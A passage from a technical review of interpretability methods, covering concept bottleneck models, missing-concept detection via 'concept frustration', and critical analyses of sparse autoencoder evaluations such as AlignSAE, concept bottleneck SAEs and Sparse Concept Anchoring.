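and the vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. If p is 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the residual disappears. At 0.93, 63% of the residual gets through, and at 0.99, 92% does. The formula relies on the observation that concept predictions become less certain on noisy images. Training also drops residuals at random and includes a task loss that uses only the constant vectors and the true labels, which is a stricter relative of the full-intervention loss.

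On clean images with incomplete concept sets, MixCEM gave up little or no accuracy:

| Data | Soft CBM | CEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, a quarter of the concepts | 56.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Animals, a tenth of the concepts | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

Noise still greatly reduced accuracy before any correction. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds and the CEM 24.1%. Corrections helped MixCEM far more, and on noisy animal photographs its accuracy exceeded the CEM's by up to about 48%. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, except on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the face images, where the researchers blame unreliable concept labels.

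They also used Koh and colleagues' bird images, whose backgrounds match the species only in training. When the concept set was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was over 10 points more accurate than a version of the CEM designed to respond well to interventions.

MixCEM does much less for attribution. Its formula depends on how certain the concept prediction is, not on what the residual contains. On a clear photograph with p at 0.99, nearly all of the residual reaches the head, including any information about the forest. The concept prediction can stay confident even when the background is unfamiliar, and the residual then gets through when it should not. The designers also note that nobody can correct a concept that the noise has made unreadable.

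In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about changed data and shortcuts are legitimate but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general. For attribution, this dismissal is too quick. Any network can learn to use the background as a shortcut, but someone who reads only the named concepts cannot notice a shortcut that runs through an unnamed latent.

### Finding out that a concept is missing

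A designer needs to know whether the concept set is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concept labels, starting with a weighted sum and moving to more flexible ones. If a flexible head succeeds where the weighted sum fails, the weighted sum was too simple. If every head does badly while an ordinary network does well from the images, the labels lack information that the task needs, though the test doesn't identify what that information is.

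Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for missing concepts that make the known ones behave inconsistently. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both, which makes no sense to the traveller until they add depth as a concept.

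The method compares the labelled concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. Each concept and each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations of a pretrained model. For two directions q and d, the similarity is

similarity(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd)

F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here p is the probability that a separate, ordinary network assigns to "yes", and g shows how that network's score changes with each activation. The average covers examples on which the network is unsure. Two directions are therefore similar if moving along them changes the prediction in similar ways.

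A feature *frustrates* a pair of concepts if the signs of their three pairwise similarities conflict. Suppose two concepts have a similarity of +0.5, while a feature has a similarity of +0.8 to one and −0.6 to the other. The product of the feature's two similarities is −0.48, so it links the concepts negatively although their direct similarity is positive. The pair's frustration score is the size of the largest such product, here 0.48.

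For a simplified model with bell-curve concepts and a weighted-sum task, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(S / N)

A missing concept harms accuracy most when it tends to push the task score in the opposite direction to a known concept. S is the variance in the task score that the known concepts can predict, and N is the variance that they cannot. In a simple example, one known and one missing concept count equally towards the answer, and the known concept's variance and N are both 1. If the two concepts are independent, S is 1 and the best accuracy is 75%. If their covariance is 0.5, S is 1.5² = 2.25 and the best accuracy rises to 81%. If it is −0.5, S is 0.5² = 0.25 and the best accuracy falls to 65%.

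In 600 synthetic data sets, frustration lowered the accuracy of CBMs and distorted the relations between their predicted concepts. Ordinary networks did equally well whether the missing concepts opposed or reinforced the known ones, so the task had not become harder. The score was higher in frustrated data, but a version of it based on ordinary geometric similarity did not reliably detect the difference.

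The researchers then tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in news headlines, using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity as concepts. The second was telling gulls from terns by white upperparts, gull-like shape and solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one CBM on the first two concepts and another on all three. Frustration between the first two concepts was lower in the CBM trained on all three, with a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks.

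The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from ten overlapping splits of each data set. The researchers also chose the three concepts because they already knew that their correlations conflicted. The result shows that adding a known missing concept can reduce frustration, but not that researchers can find one nobody had thought of.

The score also can't show that a concept set is complete. A missing concept that is independent of all the labelled ones causes no conflict, however much the answer depends on it. In the flat-Earth version of the simulation, depth still helps determine the answer, but it is unrelated to the two distances, so the method has no conflict to detect. The same is true of the forest in the three coins example.

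## Experiments on sparse autoencoders and language models

Parisini and colleagues looked for missing concepts among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns from a model's activations without labels. SAEs also appeal to people who study large language models, because nobody can list in advance every concept that such a model uses. But SAE training doesn't refer to human concepts, so a latent won't necessarily match one.

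### How a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE takes the activations of one layer of a finished model. Let x be a list of n activations. An encoder turns x into m latents, where m is much larger than n, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d is a *direction*, a list of n numbers that its latent adds to the rebuilt activations. Training minimises

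‖x − x̂‖² + s × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second keeps most latents at zero, and s sets its strength. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 2,304 activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with 80 to 320 latents active at a time.

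The hope that sparse autoencoders will find concepts rests on the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network stores more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at once. If that is right, the sparsest way to rebuild the activations may use those features. After training, a person or a language model names each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

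The encoder determines which inputs activate a latent, and the direction d determines how changing the latent affects the model. Whether a latent is one-to-one depends on the encoder, because the definition concerns what one can infer about the input from the latent's value. Steering experiments, in which researchers change a latent and observe the output, mostly test the direction.

### Why latents and concepts come apart

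A concept can be split across several latents. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "math", which an SAE may represent with one latent for algebra and another for geometry. Neither latent alone then covers all of "math", and an attribution tool will divide the concept's credit between two labels.

The sparsity penalty can also encourage one latent to take over part of another's role. Suppose that a tennis scene adds the direction t to the activations and a racket adds r, that t and r are perpendicular and have length 1, and that every racket in the data appears in a tennis scene. With one latent per concept, a picture of a racket has two latents at 1, and the penalty is 2s. A single latent whose direction lies halfway between t and r can reconstruct the same activations with a value of √2, for a penalty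 of about 1.41s. Training therefore favours a "racket" latent that also represents tennis, along with a "tennis" latent that switches off whenever a racket is visible. On pictures of rackets, an attribution tool will then assign zero attribution to the "tennis" latent.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent may carry too little information about the concept it is named after. In concept bottleneck models (CBMs), the usual problem is instead that latents predict their concepts well but also carry too much other information.

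The loss also leaves the choice of dictionary open, much as it left the choice of factors open for unlabelled VAEs. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting values can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. They propose using a CBM's labelled concepts as a partial check. If v is the direction that a CBM has learned for a concept, the check asks whether a few SAE directions add up to it:

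v ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, with no α below zero

The check must allow only a few latents, because a large dictionary can rebuild almost anything. For example, three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane are enough to make every direction. Rocchi and colleagues therefore measure sparsity alongside coverage, and they prove that none of their measures suffices alone. A concept that passes the check is somewhere in the dictionary, but it may be split over five latents, with no single latent matching it.

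### What the usual scores can detect

Nobody knows the right dictionary for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 activations and built each example from about 20 of those directions. They then gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of these, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The TopK SAE matched 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Recovering 3,200 random directions packed into 100 dimensions is difficult,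 and real models may be easier. Still, these results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the correct dictionary.

On real language models they compared trained SAEs with versions that were partly random. One version kept its random directions throughout training, another kept its random encoder weights, and a third could adjust its directions only slightly. The scores were close:

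| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison shows that the scores barely differ between an unrestricted dictionary and a heavily restricted one. It does not show that trained SAEs are no better than noise, because the restricted latents could still learn a good deal. In the third version, each latent had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts true feature meets that condition. Its similarity to the feature is 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

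In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge which marked words had activated that latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise.

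The likely reason is that a random network still gives the word "dog" a consistent starting vector, so an SAE can find a latent for "dog", and "the word dog" explains it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of words. A high score is thus evidence that a latent responds to what its explanation describes, but little evidence about whether the model has learned an abstract concept. Because the test only uses whether a latent is on or off, it also misses any unlabelled information in how strongly the latent responds.

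### Broad and narrow concepts

Absorption should be most visible where one concept includes another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with six types of SAE on three image encoders. They linked a broad latent to a narrow one if the broad one was nearly always active when the narrow one was, then checked whether the pair behaved like a general concept and a special case.

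On CLIP's image encodings, one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) produced no hierarchy, and most of the others produced little beyond two levels. An SAE trained to work at several levels of sparsity at once did better, with over 1,100 latents at the third level or deeper. Its "birds" latent had chickens beneath it, and roosters, hens and eggs beneath chickens. It also put angels under "birds", and it grouped swimming pools with billiard tables under a latent that the researchers call "pool". CLIP learned from captions, where the two share a word. Someone who sees a result attributed to the "pool" latent cannot tell whether it refers to swimming pools or billiard tables.

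Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the "tennis" latent stays active when a racket is visible, but its value falls as the "racket" latent's value rises. Among tennis pictures, a low "tennis" value therefore suggests a racket. This is unlabelled information in the sense used for CBMs, so one SAE latent can carry too little information about its own concept on some pictures and some information about another concept on the rest. Building the hierarchy into the SAE made broad and narrow latents activate together, but the supposedly narrow latents were usually no more specific than the broad ones.

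### Simple probes as a baseline

A person who already has labels can skip the SAE and train a probe directly on the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAE latents would do better, trying scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary probes did not consistently improve the results. Simple methods also achieved results similar to those of SAEs in finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, two uses for which SAEs had looked promising.

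This result concerns usefulness and doesn't show that probes are one-to-one. Probes are trained only to predict correctly, so a probe's score can vary with the background, as a soft concept's can. The result does remove one argument for tolerating misnamed latents, which is that they detect concepts better than anything else. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

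### When several concepts change together

Most of these tests examine one concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. They could correlate two of these properties, such as positive sentiment and science, in the SAEs' training data without changing the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

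Probes tracked the concepts much better than the best single SAE latents did. Most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation between two concepts passed about 0.5. Most individual latents were associated with at most one of the four properties. But the concepts were spread across multiple latents, so predictions kept improving noticeably until a probe could use at least ten.

The researchers then steered the model. For each concept value, such as "science", they picked the latent with the most influence on it, set that latent to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's last layer to see what changed. They define selectivity as

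selectivity = change in the intended concept / total change in all the other concepts

With nearly uncorrelated training data, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for three types of SAE. A selectivity of 0.30 means that the other concepts together change more than three times as much as the target concept. That total covers about eight values, so each changes roughly 40% as much as the target on average. A few latents were far more selective than average. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 made little difference in most cases, so the side effects don't come mainly from the SAE confusing concepts that occur together.

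The side effects were also additive. If steering "science" raises positive sentiment by 0.5 and steering "positive" raises it by 2, steering both raises it by about 2.5. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the latents act on separate parts of the activations, but warn that this separation does not make the effects independent.

The side effects could occur even if each latent carries only its own concept. A "science" latent might respond to science alone but have a direction that also affects sentiment, or later layers might use the subject area when they compute sentiment. Steering at five times the normal maximum may also disturb the model in ways that ordinary text never would. The clean results on single latents are the relevant ones for attribution, though they cover only four properties. The steering results are poor, and they matter more for correcting one concept without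 changing others.

### Reserving one latent for each label

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, add labels after the usual training. Their SAE reads the activations of GPT-2, a small and old language model, which they had trained to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question asks for one of six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer or work city. The SAE has 10,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones, which the researchers call slots. It first learns only to rebuild the activations. Further training then minimises

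reconstruction + 0.001 × sparsity + alignment + 0.01 × decorrelation + 0.5 × value

The *alignment* loss is small when the slot for the fact in question has the highest value of the six. The *decorrelation* loss penalises covariance between the slots and the ordinary latents. The *value* loss measures the error when a small network predicts the first word or word fragment of the answer from the single number in the correct slot.

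The main measure is matching accuracy: how often the correct slot has the highest value. Guessing would give 0.167.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy, test questions | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Matching accuracy, new phrasings | 0.165 | 0.912 |
| Successful swaps | 0.040 | 0.847 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.000065 | 0.074 |

The rise from 0.238 to 1.000 compares SAEs trained on two layers of GPT-2, the first layer and layer 6, in the middle of the model. Both SAEs were trained with labels, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of adding them. It shows that the type of question is easier to read at layer 6 than at the first layer. The perfect match at layer 6 also came with a reconstruction error more than 1,000 times larger, so the SAE there leaves out more of what the model computes at that layer.

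In a swap, the researchers add another slot's direction to the activations. The model might then name a person's university when asked for their birth date. At layer 6, swaps worked in 54% of cases at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The abstract's figure for the same kind of test, 94.8%, doesn't match the detailed results. On questions that chain two of 20 relations, such as "the classmate of the mentor of Barbara", matching accuracy was 100%, but swaps worked only 7.86% of the time, compared with 1.5% to 2.7% for an ordinary SAE.

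A language model represents far more than six or 20 relations. In a further test with 91 relations, matching accuracy was 95.6%, but 75.7% on new phrasings and people. All these tests used GPT-2 and questions built from templates.

None of these results shows that a slot carries only its label. Matching accuracy is a form of concept accuracy, and the alignment loss, like the concept loss in a CBM, allows a range of high values within which the slot can encode other information. The value loss encourages this. If the label is "birth city", the value loss trains the slot's value to reveal which city. With 50 possible cities, a slot that fully succeeded would carry up to 5.6 bits beyond its label. Yang and colleagues intend this, since they want slots to support the answer, and Espinosa Zarlenga might call such leakage benign. But an attribution to "birth city" would still mix the type of question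 with its answer.

Decorrelation doesn't prevent this. It discourages the slots and the ordinary latents from holding the same information, at least in linear form, but it doesn't determine which of them holds it.

The paper's one information-based score is also hard to interpret. The *mutual information gap* is the information the best slot carries about a relation, minus the information the second-best slot carries, divided by the relation's entropy. AlignSAE scored 0.173 and an ordinary SAE scored 0.000. Six perfect slots would score about 0.93 if the entropy is for a yes-or-no question ("is this about the birth city?") and about 0.23 if it is for the choice among six relations. AlignSAE's result is therefore mediocre under the first reading and fairly good under the second. Under either reading, the score doesn't measure information about anything outside the six relations.

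### Discarding weak latents and adding labelled ones

Kulkarni and colleagues studied image encoders that feed other models, including LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. They first scored all 65,536 latents of an SAE on two measures. A latent's *interpretability* is how closely its activations follow CLIP's ratings of the same images for the best-fitting concept. To measure *steerability*, they showed LLaVA a blank white image, set the latent to a high value, asked for one word and compared that word with the latent's name. Only about 19% of latents were above average on both. The SAE also had no latent for 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists drawn from its training images.

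Their *concept bottleneck SAE* keeps the 30,000 latents with the best combined scores and adds new ones for listed concepts that those don't cover. CLIP supplies the labels for the new latents, so no person has checked these labels image by image. The researchers report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability.

Both figures are relative increases in the average score per latent, taken over two measures and three downstream models. Only the first can be reproduced from the detailed scores. For one model, LLaVA-MORE, the two steerability measures rose by 7.3% and 6.8%, which averages 7.0%, but the paper gives 14.0%, apparently the sum. Using 7.0% instead makes the overall gain about 12.2%. The gain also varies widely between models, from 2.1% for an image generator to 27.5% for the main LLaVA model.

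The separate scores for each group of latents, on the main LLaVA model, show where the improvement comes from:

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All in the original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added with labels | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| All in the new SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Dropping the weak latents raises average interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238. Adding the labelled latents raises it only to 0.244 and slightly lowers average steerability. Most of the overall gain is what one would expect from leaving the lowest scorers out of the average. The labelled latents have the highest interpretability of any group, but they make up only about 7% of the new SAE.

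A high interpretability score means that a latent follows CLIP's ratings for a concept. As with other machine-made labels, a latent that copies CLIP's mistakes will also score well. The researchers also report a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. This score can be higher for a latent with extra content, even though it seems closer to a test for such content. Black-winged birds in forests resemble each other more than black-winged birds in general do, so a latent that responds only to those in forests could score higher than one that responds to all black-winged birds.

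The method shows that the added latents respond to their labelled concepts, but training further encourages them to encode other information as well. Discarding over 35,000 latents makes the reconstruction worse, and the added latents are trained partly to repair it. They can reduce the reconstruction loss by encoding information that the discarded latents held and the remaining ones lack.

### Fixing a concept's place in advance

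*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* raises a problem with any method that searches a finished model for a concept. Someone who finds latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and switches them all off may not know whether they have found every one. In Sparse Concept Anchoring, the method the paper describes, researchers choose the concept's location before training.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on a very small network that squeezes a colour into four or five latents and rebuilds it. The network scales each list of latents z to length 1. Training adds two terms to the reconstruction loss. One spreads the colours apart, and the other applies only to examples labelled "red":

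anchor loss = 1 − z · v

Here v is (1, 0, 0, 0), the direction chosen for red, so the loss is zero when a red example has 1 in the first latent and 0 in the others. About 83 noisy labels among 96,064 training examples were enough.

They then removed red in two ways. *Suppression* leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the red component from the latents whenever the network runs, so anyone can reverse it. *Deletion* permanently zeroes the weights into and out of the first latent. The table shows the resulting increase in reconstruction error.

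| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Suppression, reserved latent | Deletion, reserved latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both methods removed red, judged against the errors expected if red came out as mid-grey (0.25) or as a random colour (0.33).

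With only an anchor, deleting the latent for red also destroyed cyan, the opposite colour, which the network had apparently stored as negative values of the same latent. Suppression spared cyan, probably because the subtraction acted only on positive values. The formula in the paper would remove negative values too, but the plots show that half of the space intact. The latent therefore responded to red as intended, and suppressing it revealed no problem, even though it also carried information about cyan.

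To prevent this, the researchers reserved the latent for red. Early in training, they pushed all examples away from it, including red ones, and later let the anchor pull the red ones back. Deletion then did not harm cyan.

Deleting the latent gives better evidence that it encodes only red than matching accuracy or the interpretability scores do. If the network rebuilds every other colour perfectly without the latent, it did not depend on the latent for them. The latent could still duplicate information stored elsewhere, which deletion would not reveal but a saliency map might. Deletion also degrades the reconstruction of orange in proportion to its similarity to red, so the latent measures degrees of redness rather than acting as a yes-or-no label.

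The table describes the best of 60 training runs for each design. The researchers measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage, with 1 as a perfect fit. Across all the runs, suppression in the anchor-only design averaged 0.95 with a spread of 0.02, while deletion from a reserved latent averaged 0.86 with a spread of 0.15. A designer who wants permanent removal would therefore have to train several networks and check each one.

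Colours are also an easy case, because their similarity can be computed directly. Fraser and Wielopolski have not tried the method on a language model, where they expect abstract concepts to need more labels. A language model's residual connections, which pass information from one layer to the next unchanged, could also carry an anchored concept past the reserved latents. This would be a side channel like those in CBMs, so deleting the latent would leave the concept in the model.
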